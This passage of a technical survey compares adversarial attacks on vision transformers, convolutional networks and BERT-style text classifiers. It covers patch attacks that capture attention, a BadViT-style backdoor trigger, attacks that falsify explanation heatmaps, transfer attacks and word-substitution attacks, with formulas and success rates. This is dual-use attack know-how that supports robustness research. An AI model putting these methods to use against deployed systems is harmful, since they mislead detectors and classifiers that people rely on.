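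Before computing the logits for this loss, the attack rescales the queries and keys in each head to an average length of 1, so that heads with large vectors do not dominate. Without this step, ViT-B's accuracy under attack was 81.6%, compared with 3.1% when the attack used the classification loss alone. The smooth maximum matters less, since a plain average over heads and layers worked about as well.

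### When one key can win every query

A loss on the logits helps only if changing one token can move its key far enough. Lovisotto and colleagues studied this with artificial tokens, which are random vectors whose components have mean $\mu$ and variance 1. The query matrix multiplies each vector by $-w$ and the key matrix multiplies it by $w$. The attacker may change every component of one token by up to $\varepsilon$, and succeeds if that token gets an attention weight of at least 0.99 from more than 95% of the queries.

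If the attacker subtracts $\varepsilon$ from every component, the logit between that token's key and a typical query rises by about

$$\Delta b\approx w^2\,\mu\,\varepsilon\,\sqrt{d_k}.$$

This expression follows from the set-up and matches the paper's experiments. The attacker needs a smaller $\varepsilon$ when the projection weights $w$ are large, when the dimension $d_k$ is high and when the inputs are uncentred ($\mu$ is far from zero). With $w=\mu=\varepsilon=1$ and $d_k=64$, the logit rises by about 8, or by 32 if $w$ is doubled.

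The third condition has a geometric explanation. With uncentred inputs, the queries and keys form separate clusters, so any key that moves towards the query cluster becomes more similar to all the queries. If the inputs are centred on zero, the two clusters overlap, and moving a key closer to some queries moves it away from others.

Trained vision transformers tend to meet all three conditions. Their query and key vectors have many dimensions, and the layers that normalise the tokens before attention add learned offsets that leave the tokens uncentred. Training also enlarges the projection weights. In the first layer of ViT-B, the largest singular value of $W_QW_K^\top$, which measures how much the two matrices can amplify a change, was 61 after training, compared with 0.8 for random weights.

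These conditions do not predict which trained model will be easier to attack. DeiT-B's largest singular value was higher than ViT-B's in each of the first six layers (175 in the first), but DeiT-B withstood Attention-Fool better.

### How much the attention loss adds

Lovisotto and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images with white-box access. They put a 16×16-pixel adversarial patch in the top left corner, exactly covering one image patch, and ran PGD for 250 steps. They also tried PGD with momentum, which follows a running average of past gradients and is less likely to get stuck. The table gives robust accuracy for the loss variant that targets the class token.

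| Model | PGD | PGD with attention loss | PGD with momentum | Momentum and attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 13.5% | 2.6% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B-384 | 31.2% | 13.0% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B | 36.0% | 33.7% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B-384 | 58.8% | 57.2% | 41.7% | 40.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 55.1% | – | 49.0% | – |

The models marked 384 take images of 384×384 pixels, of which the adversarial patch covers 0.17% instead of 0.5%.

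On the two ViTs, the attention loss made the attack much stronger. On DeiT-B-384, it lowered robust accuracy by less than two points, while momentum lowered it by 17. The version of the loss that averages over all queries weakened the momentum attack on DeiT-B, raising robust accuracy from 16.8% to 19.3%. On ViT-B, momentum alone strengthened the attack nearly as much as the attention loss alone. The model's apparent resistance to adversarial patches was therefore due partly to a weak optimiser and partly to PGD's neglect of attention.

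Lovisotto and colleagues also ran Patch-Fool's attention loss with the same optimiser and patch position. It left ViT-B with 17.5% accuracy, making it a weaker attack than momentum PGD without any attention loss. This supports the use of logits, although it tests only Patch-Fool's loss, not its choice of image patch.

In targeted attacks, the new loss gave no consistent benefit. With momentum, it raised the attack success rate on ViT-B only from 42.7% to 43.6%, and without momentum it lowered the rate from 30.0% to 19.5%. All these tests used the same target class. The momentum attack without the new loss succeeded on 38.9% of images against ResNet-50 and 4.7% against DeiT-B-384, so the transformer was not always easier to attack.

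The comparison with ResNet-50 also depends on where the adversarial patch is. Moving it from the corner to the centre lowered ResNet-50's accuracy under momentum PGD from 49.0% to 31.1%. The transformers' accuracy changed much less, from 0.1% to 0.2% for ViT-B and from 13.1% to 11.7% for DeiT-B. DeiT-B-384 was easier to fool than ResNet-50 when the patch was in the corner but harder when it was in the centre, where its accuracy stayed at or above 42%. Testing only corner patches therefore overstates ResNet-50's robustness.

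### One token against a whole detector

The clearest evidence for attention capture comes from DETR, a model that finds and labels objects in an image. DETR passes the image through a CNN and feeds the output to a transformer as a grid of tokens. The usual measure for such models is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a model finds more of the objects, labels them correctly and makes fewer false detections.

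Lovisotto and colleagues placed an adversarial patch of 64×64 pixels, less than 0.64% of the image, near the top left corner. They tried to make DETR miss objects elsewhere in the image, and excluded detections that mostly overlapped the patch from the score. Their attention loss targeted one of at least 625 keys in the first transformer layer.

The effect of the attention loss varied with DETR's CNN backbone. With a ResNet-101, mAP was 54.4 on clean images, 31.8 under an attack using only the classification loss, and 2.1 when the attention loss was added. With a ResNet-50, the scores were 53.0, 34.9 and 21.0. The attention loss alone also reduced the ResNet-101 version's mAP to 2.1. On the ResNet-50 version with a smaller patch of 48×48 pixels, it did no better than the classification loss.

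The CNN spreads the adversarial patch's influence over several tokens, so a test on 100 images checked whether the one targeted token was responsible. Replacing only that token with the one from the clean image raised the ResNet-101 version's mAP from 2.1 to 48.9. After the attack without the attention loss, the same replacement raised it only from 31.8 to 33.4. This is much stronger evidence than an altered attention map, because it shows that the captured token caused the missed detections.

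### Damaged and hostile image patches

A ViT's ability to shift attention between tokens can also protect it. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) compare ViTs with ResNets under accidental damage as well as deliberate attack. To keep differences in training from confounding the result, they trained a ResNet-50 with the same recipe as DeiT-S, and a ResNet-18 with the same recipe as the smaller DeiT-Ti.

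To test accidental damage, the researchers applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at the highest severity to randomly chosen image patches. To test deliberate attacks, they optimised the pixels of one or more patches for 10,000 steps. The fooling rate is the percentage of attacks that succeeded on images both models had originally classified correctly.

| Changed image patches | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
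|---|---|---|
| 32 with natural corruption | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| 96 with natural corruption | 7.4% | 18.2% |
| All 196 with natural corruption | 38.9% | 49.8% |
| 1 adversarial | 61.5% | 30.6% |
| 2 adversarial | 95.4% | 59.3% |

Gu and colleagues attribute both sets of results in the table to attention. In their visualisations, DeiT gives little attention to naturally damaged image patches and more to adversarial ones, while the ResNet treats damaged regions much like any others.

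The paper's numerical evidence is weaker than its pictures suggest. It measures the gradient of the wrong class with respect to each pixel and reports how often the largest value lay inside the adversarial patch. This happened in 9.6% of cases for DeiT-S and 0.3% for ResNet-50, so in about 90% of cases the pixel to which DeiT-S was most sensitive lay outside the patch.

Tests on other designs also support this explanation. MLP-Mixer cuts an image into the same kind of patches but has no attention, and one adversarial patch fooled it 31.4% of the time, about as often as a ResNet. Swin, which restricts attention to local windows, also resisted the attack about as well as the CNNs. This suggests that global attention contributes more to the vulnerability than dividing the image into patches does.

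The results with small pixel changes are harder to reconcile. Gu and colleagues limited the change in one image patch to about 8/255 and fooled DeiT-Ti on 11.2% of images and ResNet-18 on 2.9%. Under a limit of 8/255, Fu and colleagues had found ResNet-18 more vulnerable, with accuracy falling by about 26 points, compared with about 14 for DeiT-Ti. These figures do not isolate the effect of architecture, because Fu and colleagues used public models with different training recipes and the two groups chose image patches and ran their attacks differently.

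As a remedy, Gu and colleagues propose smoothing the attention by dividing every logit by a temperature $T>1$ before the softmax:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{b_{ij}/T}}{\sum_l e^{b_{il}/T}}.$$

In the example with 197 tokens, a key whose logit is 8 higher than the others gets an attention weight of 0.94. Dividing the logits by a temperature of $T=2$ reduces the lead to 4 and the weight to about 0.22. Gu and colleagues report that this smoothing made DeiT more robust to adversarial patches at several temperatures and rarely reduced its ordinary accuracy, but Swin hardly benefited.

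Smoothing makes capture harder but does not prevent it, because an attacker who achieves a lead of 16 at $T=2$ regains a weight of 0.94. Stronger defences would have to limit one token's influence or certify the prediction against any patch of a given size.

### Moving the adversarial patch

An attacker editing a digital image can align an adversarial patch with the model's grid of image patches, but one who sticks a printed patch onto an object cannot control where the grid will fall.

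Gu and colleagues computed adversarial patches for one position and then shifted them. A sideways or vertical shift of a single pixel reduced the fooling rate on DeiT-S to about 0.3%, while a shift of 16 pixels, which lines the adversarial patch up with the neighbouring image patch, reduced it to about 8%. On DeiT-Ti the rates were about 2.5% after one pixel and 29% after 16. Alignment therefore helps, but even an aligned patch becomes much less effective when moved. Fu and colleagues found that patches computed for the centre of an image worked to some extent on neighbouring squares and poorly on distant ones.

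These tests move an adversarial patch after it has been optimised. Alignment matters less if the attacker optimises the patch for its final position. Gu and colleagues optimised patches at random positions, where they could overlap several image patches. The fooling rate on DeiT-S fell from 61.5% for aligned patches to 47.9%. Without alignment, the attacker mainly loses the ability to reuse a patch.

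In *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, Shao (2023) trained a generator, a five-layer convolutional network that turns random noise into a reusable adversarial patch called a G-Patch. (This Shao is not the lead author of the 2021 comparison of ViTs and CNNs.) Each training step pastes the patch at a random position on an image, passes the result to the target ViT, whose weights stay fixed, and updates the generator to make the attacker's chosen class more likely. Training covers many images and positions, so the finished patch does not depend on any one of them.

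This flexibility requires a much larger patch. On ViT-B, the attack success rate was 6.7% with a patch of 48×48 pixels, 69.6% with 64×64 and 97.1% with 80×80. The largest patch covers almost 13% of the image and has 25 times the area of the patch in Attention-Fool. It completely fills at least 16 image patches wherever it is placed, so the attacker no longer needs to align it with the grid.

G-Patches worked even better on Swin, with a success rate of 59.5% at 48×48 pixels. Gu and colleagues had found Swin about as robust as CNNs against one small adversarial patch. Local attention windows may help when the attacker controls one token, but they gave Swin no advantage over ViT-B against a larger patch. Shao did not measure attention, so these success rates do not show that a G-Patch works by capturing it.

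Shao also printed G-Patches on paper and used a phone to photograph them beside objects indoors and outdoors. The published examples include wrong predictions made when the paper was bent or the camera tilted. They show that a physical attack is possible, but without a success rate they give little evidence of how reliable it is.

### Planted triggers and attacks on the whole image

An attacker who can tamper with a model's training can plant the weakness in advance. BadViT, a backdoor attack on vision transformers, uses a patch-sized trigger that draws the model's attention away from the rest of the image. The attacker adds the trigger to some of the training images and labels them with a chosen class. The trained model behaves normally on images without the trigger but tends to output the chosen class when the trigger appears.

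Two later attacks act on attention without confining the change to a small region. The first is the Attention-Focused Offensive Gradient (AFOG), which Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025. The "attention" in its name refers to a map that the attack learns for itself, with one number per pixel value. AFOG builds the altered image as

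$$x_{adv}=\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}(x+A\odot P),$$

where $P$ is a perturbation, $A$ is the learned map and $\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}$ is a projection like the one in PGD. The map starts at 1 everywhere. In each of ten steps, the attack uses the gradient to update both $P$ and $A$, so that the perturbation grows where it does the most damage. Its loss measures how far the detector's boxes and class labels have moved from those on the clean image.

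With a perturbation budget of 0.031, AFOG reduced the mAP of a DETR with a ResNet-50 from 42.1 to 4.1 and that of a Swin-based detector from 56.8 to 7.3. Two of the 12 transformer detectors were more resistant, with DETA keeping an mAP of 25.6 and AlignDETR 18.1. A variant designed to make detectors miss every object reduced their scores to 3.7 and 1.6. The learned map contributed modestly, improving the attack by 15.1% on average over the same method without it.

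AFOG changes about 97% of the pixels, so its results are little evidence about small patches. Yahn and colleagues list DETR's mAP as 21.0 under Attention-Fool and 4.1 under AFOG, but Attention-Fool changed less than 1% of the image. AFOG also reduced the mAP of three CNN detectors to below 3, so it does not depend on self-attention. In several examples, DETR's own attention no longer matched the objects when the attack succeeded, but still did when it failed. This mismatch could be a cause of the failed detection or another symptom of it.

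The second attack, A-SAGE, scatters attention across the image. Zheng, Li and Liu, in *Manipulating the Mind's Eye*, presented it at the AI conference AAAI in 2026. It targets both the prediction and the heatmap that engineers use to see which parts of the image led to it. It minimises

$$L=L_{class}+0.4\,L_{attn}+0.6\,L_{lrp}.$$

The first term lowers the score of the correct class. The second is the negative of the average entropy of the attention weights, where the entropy for query $i$ is

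$$H_i=-\sum_j a_{ij}\log_2 a_{ij}.$$

Entropy is highest when attention is spread evenly. With 197 tokens, the maximum is about 7.6 bits, but entropy is only 0.8 bits when one key has a weight of 0.94 and the others share the rest equally. A-SAGE therefore pushes attention in the opposite direction from Patch-Fool and Attention-Fool.

The third term alters the heatmap, which is produced by layer-wise relevance propagation. This method works backwards through the network to calculate how much each image patch contributed to the output (its relevance). A-SAGE lowers the relevance of the patches that mattered most in the original image and raises that of the background. The heatmap can then look like a plausible explanation for the wrong answer.

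Zheng and colleagues used A-SAGE, an attack that spreads attention more evenly, to compute perturbations on one vision transformer, CaiT-S. They changed each pixel value by at most 16/255 and tested the perturbations on other models. The attack success rate was 79.4% on ViT-B and 49.7% on ResNet-50. ResNet-50 has no self-attention, so part of the attack's success must come from another weakness that the models share. Smoothing attention with a higher temperature is unlikely to help against A-SAGE, because it also spreads attention more evenly.

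## Why do attacks transfer poorly between convolutional networks and vision transformers?

The A-SAGE perturbations, computed on one transformer, fooled another transformer (ViT-B) far more often than they fooled a CNN. Such a gap matters to an attacker who must choose a surrogate without knowing the target's architecture.

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues allows the broadest comparison because it tests more than a hundred transfer attacks on the same 1,000 images, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. In most tests the surrogate is a ResNet-50, and the undefended victims are three other CNNs and four transformers. The table gives attack success rates for perturbations made on the ResNet-50.

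| Attack | VGG-16 (CNN) | Inception-v3 (CNN) | Swin | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated FGSM | 36.5% | 17.7% | 15.7% | 7.5% |
| Momentum FGSM | 57.9% | 37.4% | 28.1% | 14.5% |
| DIM | 71.0% | 57.1% | 45.3% | 27.5% |
| MEF | 95.3% | 91.4% | 88.3% | 68.4% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 98.7% | 96.3% | 90.6% |

Iterated FGSM fools VGG-16 about five times as often as ViT, but Inception-v3 is hardly easier to fool than Swin. Whether a model is a CNN or a transformer is therefore only a rough guide to which other models share its weaknesses.

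The other attacks are designed to keep the perturbation from fitting the surrogate too closely. One uses momentum, and another, DIM, randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient computation. MEF searches for a flat maximum, where the loss stays high if the image changes slightly, and OPS averages gradients over many random transformations and small random changes. Momentum and DIM raise success more on VGG-16 than on ViT, so the gap between the two models grows from 29 points to about 43. The gap is 27 points with MEF and 8 with OPS.

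Targeted attacks transfer much less well. L2T, which learns a sequence of image transformations, had the highest average success of the targeted attacks the benchmark ran on ResNet-50. Using 300 steps instead of ten, it made VGG-16 choose the attacker's class for 80.5% of images and ViT for 41.5%. Many other targeted attacks succeeded against ViT on fewer than 10% of images.

### What the surrogate and the victim share

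*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains poor transfer by dividing the surrogate's gradient into two parts. One part reflects features that many models use to recognise an object, and the other reflects features specific to the surrogate. An iterative attack exploits both because both raise the surrogate's loss, but only the first is likely to mislead another model.

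Using more CNN surrogates improves transfer to some extent. When Wang and colleagues attacked four CNNs at once, the success rate on ViT rose from 14.5% to 32.2%. A perturbation that fools all four cannot depend on features peculiar to one of them, but it can still depend on features that CNNs share and transformers lack.

CNNs are more sensitive than ViTs to high-frequency perturbations, which may contribute to the poor transfer, but blurring the gradient does not close the gap. If fine detail were the main obstacle, smoothing the perturbation should help it transfer to transformers. In the benchmark, however, the translation-invariant attack, which blurs the gradient before each step, lowered success on Swin from 28.1% to 19.0%. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested the same attack with transformer surrogates in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*. It did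 worse than iterated FGSM on all eight transformer victims and better on all four ordinary CNNs. They attribute this to the CNNs' tendency to detect a feature wherever it appears, which the attack was designed to exploit.

### From transformers to CNNs

Transfer from transformers to CNNs is less consistently poor. Wei and colleagues used iterated FGSM to compute perturbations on four transformers, again at 16/255. The average success rate was about 26% on other transformers and 14% on CNNs.

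Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found no such gap in *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability*. Momentum FGSM attacks generated on a ViT had success rates of 39.4% to 58.4% on four CNNs and 40.4% to 55.0% on three other transformers. The choice of target models and images may partly explain the disagreement. Wei and colleagues used only images that every model had classified correctly, while Liu and colleagues sampled theirs at random. A less accurate CNN such as VGG-16 would misclassify some of those random images even without an attack, which could raise the measured success rate against it.

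These results also suggest that attacks transfer much better from ViT to ResNet-50 than in the other direction. Momentum FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on 39.4% of images when the surrogate was ViT, but fooled ViT on 14.5% when the surrogate was ResNet-50. The two figures come from different image sets, so the size of the difference is approximate.

The division between convolutional networks and transformers is even less clear when the surrogate combines convolutions with self-attention, as Visformer does. Gao and colleagues ran a momentum attack on Visformer with a budget of 8/255, and the resulting images fooled Inception-v3 31.2% of the time and ViT-B 18.5% of the time.

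### Removing the attention gradient

Most attacks designed for transformer surrogates change how the surrogate computes its gradient or its output, without changing the victim model. The simplest is Pay No Attention (PNA), by Wei and colleagues. Lovisotto and colleagues split an attention head's gradient into two terms, one for changes in the attention weights and one for changes in the values. PNA drops the first term and keeps the second. The surrogate's prediction stays the same, but the attack no longer searches for pixel changes that redirect attention.

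The same work combines PNA with two other changes. The first, PatchOut, perturbs a random 130 of the 196 image patches at each step, so the perturbation cannot depend on all of them acting together. The second adds a loss term that favours a larger total perturbation within the permitted limit. The table shows average success with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate and without momentum.

| Added to iterated FGSM | Other transformers | Ordinary CNNs |
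|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| PatchOut | 34.9% | 12.6% |
| Larger-perturbation term | 37.8% | 16.6% |
| PNA | 42.5% | 18.8% |
| All three | 59.2% | 36.2% |

PNA helps most on its own. The larger-perturbation term, which has nothing to do with transformers, helps more than PatchOut.

The combined gain of 26 to 32 points in this table is measured from a weak starting point. Momentum alone reached 49.1% on transformers and 35.6% on CNNs, and adding all three changes to it gave 59.7% and 48.8%, a gain of 11 to 13 points.

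### Other ways to change the surrogate

Self-ensembling, which Naseer and colleagues introduced in 2021, makes several classifiers out of one transformer. It applies the classification layer to the class token after every block, not just the last, and the attacker tries to make all the resulting predictions wrong together. An optional refinement module, trained on ImageNet, makes the class tokens from early blocks easier to classify.

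Self-ensembling needs a class token in many blocks, which some transformers lack. In tests by Wei and colleagues, self-ensembling without refinement raised average success on ordinary CNNs by less than one percentage point over iterated FGSM. The refined version did much better in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, fooling VGG-16 on 82.7% of images and PiT, a transformer with pooling layers, on 41.5%.

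Token gradient regularisation (TGR) removes the most extreme token gradients in the attention and feed-forward layers during the backward pass, on the assumption that these outliers are specific to the surrogate model. A later method, gradient normalisation scaling (GNS), also adjusts the moderate gradients.

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement*, change the surrogate's forward computation instead. Forward Propagation Refinement (FPR) has two parts. In selected layers, it multiplies each weight in the attention matrix $A$ by a random number and applies a second softmax:

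$$A'=\mathrm{softmax}(A\odot M),\qquad M_{ij}\sim U(1-d,\,1+d).$$

For ViT-B, $d=25$, so the random factors lie between −24 and 26. If one key has an attention weight of 0.94, a factor of 20 makes its input to the second softmax 18.8 and it receives nearly all the attention, while a factor of −20 leaves it with almost none. If all 197 keys start with equal weights, the products are so small that attention stays almost even. The random factors therefore switch strong attention links on and off between steps, and a perturbation that depends on one link stops working.

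The second part of FPR averages each block's output over the attack's steps:

$$\widehat{E}_t=\eta\,\widehat{E}_{t-1}+s\,E_t,$$

where $E_t$ is the block's output at step $t$, and for ViT-B $\eta=0.3$ and $s=0.8$. This steadies the token vectors in the same way that momentum steadies the gradient. With a ViT-B surrogate, the attention step alone reached 78.4% on CNNs and the averaging alone 79.6%. Together they reached 83.8%, compared with 50.2% for momentum FGSM.

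Liu and colleagues observe that a ViT can lose part of its computation and still classify well, and they use this redundancy to vary the surrogate during the attack. One operation sets random attention logits to zero before the softmax. The affected keys still receive some attention, because $e^0=1$, but they lose any advantage they had. As the share of zeroed logits grew to 0.4, the attack's success on the surrogate stayed high, while its success on other models rose and then fell, peaking at a different share for each victim.

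Another operation shuffles attention between heads. If $\pi$ is a random reordering of the heads, head $h$ computes

$$O_h=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_{\pi(h)}K_{\pi(h)}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V_h.$$

Shuffling gives each head another head's attention weights but leaves its values unchanged. Moderate shuffling improved transfer, but shuffling too many heads in too many layers made it worse.

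The full method also adds tokens from the unaltered image, randomly disables parts of the feed-forward layers, and learns which operations to use in each block. It can also append trained tokens that make the surrogate harder to attack, which takes less compute than adversarially training a surrogate. With 400 of these tokens, average attack success rose from 54.1% to 69.8%.

*TESSER* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) combines gradient scaling with smoothing. The attack slightly blurs the altered image before each pass through the surrogate and adjusts each token's gradient according to the token's importance, estimated from the length of its vector. Guesmi and Shafique report success rates 10.9 points higher on CNNs and 7.2 points higher on transformers than Adaptive Token Tuning (ATT), an earlier attack that weakens and truncates token gradients.

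TESSER's printed formula does not match its stated mechanism. The formula scales the gradient of token $i$ by $s_i=\gamma+\lambda(1-\hat\alpha_i)$, where $\hat\alpha_i$ runs from 0 for the least important token to 1 for the most important. With $\gamma=\lambda=0.5$, the least important token gets a factor of 1 and the most important gets 0.5, but Guesmi and Shafique describe the opposite effect. The formula matches their description only if $\lambda$ is negative, so the explanation based on meaningful image regions needs to be checked against the code.

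### How large are the gains?

Wang and colleagues warn that many papers compare a new attack with weak or unsuitable baselines. For example, when crafted on ResNet-50, the later gradient attack AI-FGTM had an average success rate of 36.3% over all 13 models in the benchmark, including defended ones. Momentum FGSM averaged 38.3%, and the older VMI-FGSM, which corrects each gradient using nearby points, averaged 52.7%.

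The benchmark does not include momentum FGSM on the same ViT surrogate as a baseline for attacks designed for transformers. Liu and colleagues ran that baseline with the same budget and victim architectures, but on different images. The table compares average success in these two studies and in the one by Ren and colleagues. The first two columns cover the same seven unseen architectures, and the last covers 12.

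| Attack on ViT-B | Wang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum FGSM | – | 47.9% | 50.9% |
| ATA | 34.6% | – | – |
| FDAP | 50.6% | – | – |
| PNA with PatchOut | 58.8% | – | 68.8% |
| Self-ensembling, refined | 62.3% | – | – |
| TGR | 68.8% | 64.2% | 76.9% |
| FPR | 69.3% | 61.1% | 84.3% |
| ATT | 72.2% | – | – |
| PGN | – | 74.9% | – |
| Full redundancy method | 85.0% | 85.0% | – |

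ATA, which disturbs attention and token embeddings, clearly failed to beat momentum FGSM. It did worse on five of the seven victim models, including all three transformers, and fooled Swin on only 8.4% of images. FDAP, which makes middle-layer features less varied, did worse than momentum FGSM on Swin and only about three points better on average. Different images could explain that small a difference, but they are unlikely to explain ATA's 13-point shortfall.

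The comparison with PGN does more to weaken the case for transformer-specific attacks. PGN is a general method that searches for flat maxima and uses no knowledge of attention or tokens. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it beat TGR, GNS and FPR by more than ten points each, and only their own method did better.

The measured advantage of FPR over TGR also varies between studies. It was 7.4 points in Ren and colleagues' tests and 0.5 in the benchmark, while Liu and colleagues found FPR three points worse. Ren and colleagues chose the layers and random factors separately for each surrogate, and less careful settings in the other studies could explain some of the difference. The result for the redundancy method is better supported, because Wang and colleagues obtained the same average as the method's inventors.

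Testing details can also change these numbers. Wang and colleagues note that newer published weights for ResNets are more robust than older ones, so two papers that attack "ResNet-50" may be attacking models with different weights. Several studies test images stored as floating-point numbers, although a real attacker would usually have to save them as ordinary image files, which rounds the pixel values.

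### Why attention helps one attack and hinders another

Attention-Fool makes a patch attack stronger by adding a loss on the attention logits, while PNA improves transfer by discarding the gradient through attention. The two results are compatible because a white-box attacker can exploit any weakness of the target, while a transfer attacker needs one that the surrogate and target share. A white-box attack can exploit a single head in one layer whose queries happen to align with a particular key. A transfer attacker who finds such a head in the surrogate has no reason to expect the same one in the target, which may have no attention heads at all.

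Wei and colleagues divided the 12 layers of a ViT into three groups and tried all eight combinations of keeping or discarding the attention gradient in each group. Attacks transferred best when they discarded the gradient in every layer and worst when they kept it in every layer.

The size of PNA's effect is still surprising, because Lovisotto and colleagues found that the term PNA discards is usually about 20 times smaller than the one it keeps. One possible reason is that these attacks use only the sign of each pixel's gradient. Where the larger terms nearly cancel, a small term can determine whether a pixel becomes lighter or darker, and these changes can add up over several steps.

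Attention can still contribute to transfer if the attack does not depend on one fixed attention pattern. Ren and colleagues compared PNA with the attention step from FPR, applying both to the same five layers. PNA, which removes the attention gradient in those layers completely, averaged 60.6%, while the FPR step, which varies the attention pattern and keeps some of the gradient, averaged 80.3%.

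### A defence that combines both designs

An image made to fool a transformer will probably not fool a CNN, and vice versa, so combining the two models could serve as a defence. Mahmood and colleagues built such an ensemble from a ViT and a Big Transfer CNN. For each input, the defence chooses one model at random and returns its prediction. An attack that always fools the ViT but never the CNN therefore succeeds only half the time.

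The ensemble protected well against the attackers in their study who could not see the models' weights. A white-box attacker, however, can compute both gradients and look for one image that fools both models. Ordinary PGD on either model alone does not do this, so Mahmood and colleagues devised the Self-Attention Gradient Attack. It works like PGD but follows the sign of

$$G=\alpha_C\,\nabla_x L_C+\alpha_T\,\big(\phi\odot\nabla_x L_T\big),$$

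where $L_C$ and $L_T$ are the losses of the CNN and the transformer. The map $\phi$ combines the transformer's attention weights across its layers with the image itself, and gives more influence to pixels in regions that the transformer attends to. The weights $\alpha_C$ and $\alpha_T$ balance the two models. Without them, the model with the larger gradient could determine nearly every sign, and the attack would fool that model alone.

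If the final image fools both models, the random choice between them no longer matters. Mahmood and colleagues concluded that the ensemble is not secure against a white-box attacker. An image made to fool one model rarely fools the other, but images that fool both exist close to the original, and an attack that targets both models at once finds them.

Newer transfer attacks also weaken the protection against attackers who cannot see the weights. Suppose a defence chooses at random between VGG-16 and ViT, and the attacker has only a ResNet-50. The expected attack success rate is the average of the rates on the two models, which is 22% for iterated FGSM and about 95% for OPS, based on the benchmark figures. OPS needs many more gradient computations per image, but the attacker can do them all on the surrogate without querying the defender.

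## How are attacks computed when the input is text?

Pixel attacks such as PGD do not work directly on text, because tokens are discrete. BERT has one learned vector, or embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. In the review "The film was dull", PGD could shift the embedding of "dull" slightly in the direction that raises the loss. But the shifted vector would not match any token's embedding, so the attacker could not type it. Rounding it to the nearest token would usually give "dull" again, because the shift is too small to bring the vector closer to another token.

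Meaning is a second difficulty, because changing a single word can reverse a review. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, in *HotFlip* (2017), give the example of changing "good" to "bad" in a sentence praising a film. A classifier that then changes its answer is right to do so. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, therefore require two things of an adversarial text:

$$F(X_{adv})\neq F(X)\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Sim}(X_{adv},X)\ge\varepsilon,$$

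where $F$ is the predicted label and $\mathrm{Sim}$ scores how close two texts are in meaning. Here $\varepsilon$ is a minimum similarity, whereas for images it was a maximum change.

If each word of a 20-word review has 50 possible replacements, there are $51^{20}$ versions of the review, or about $10^{34}$. Nobody can test them all, so the attacks differ mainly in the method used to choose which versions to try.

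### Replacing the words that matter most

TextFooler, the attack by Jin and colleagues, needs only the scores that a classifier returns for each label. It begins by deleting each word in turn and measuring how far the score of the correct label falls:

$$I_i=F_y(X)-F_y(X_{\setminus i}).$$

Suppose a classifier gives "The film was dull" a score of 0.95 for "negative". If the score drops to 0.93 without "film" and 0.55 without "dull", the words' importances are 0.02 and 0.40, so the attack starts with "dull". When deleting a word changes the predicted label, its importance also includes the rise in the new label's score. The attack skips common function words such as "the".

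TextFooler starts with the most important word and collects up to 50 near-synonyms, using word vectors built for finding them. It discards any that are a different part of speech or that make the sentence too different from the original, as measured by a separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder. It then queries the classifier with each remaining candidate. If any of them changes the label, the attack picks the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the correct label's score most and moves on to the next most important word.

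In one negative review, this search changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and a recurrent network reversed its verdict.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) replaced the synonym list with BERT. BERT was trained partly to predict masked words, so it can propose words that suit the whole sentence. The attack ranks words much as TextFooler does, but masks each word instead of deleting it. It then gives BERT the complete sentence, with nothing masked, and takes the most probable tokens at each position as candidate replacements. The original word stays visible because, if the last word were hidden, "I like the cat" and "I like the dog" would be equally good sentences. This also saves time, since one pass through BERT gives candidates for every position.

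BERT does not reliably distinguish synonyms from antonyms. For example, both "dull" and "exciting" fit after "The film was." For sentiment tasks, Li and colleagues therefore use a dictionary to filter out antonyms, but they acknowledge that some antonyms and irrelevant words still get through.

The table gives the original results from 2019 and 2020, each measured on 1,000 texts. MR contains single sentences from film reviews, and IMDB contains full reviews averaging 215 words.

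| Attack | Model and data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | CNN, MR | 78.0% | 2.8% | 14.3% | 123 |
| TextFooler | LSTM, MR | 80.7% | 3.1% | 14.9% | 126 |
| TextFooler | BERT, MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| TextFooler | LSTM, IMDB | 89.8% | 0.3% | 5.1% | 666 |
| TextFooler | BERT, IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
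| BERT-Attack | LSTM, IMDB | 89.8% | 10.2% | 2.7% | – |
| BERT-Attack | BERT, IMDB | 90.9% | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |

These attacks need few queries compared with image attacks, where 100,000 is not unusual. An attack on an MR sentence uses about 20 of its 166 queries to rank the words and the rest to try replacements. The ranking is essential. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words in BERT's input but chose them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

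TextFooler left BERT more accurate than the older networks, which agrees with the earlier finding that self-attentive models resist word changes better than LSTMs. But under BERT-Attack, the accuracy gap on IMDB was only about one point. BERT-Attack did better than TextFooler against BERT but worse against the LSTM, although it changed fewer words in the LSTM's inputs. The size of BERT's advantage therefore depends on the attack, and pre-training may be one cause of that advantage.

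### Using the gradient to choose a swap

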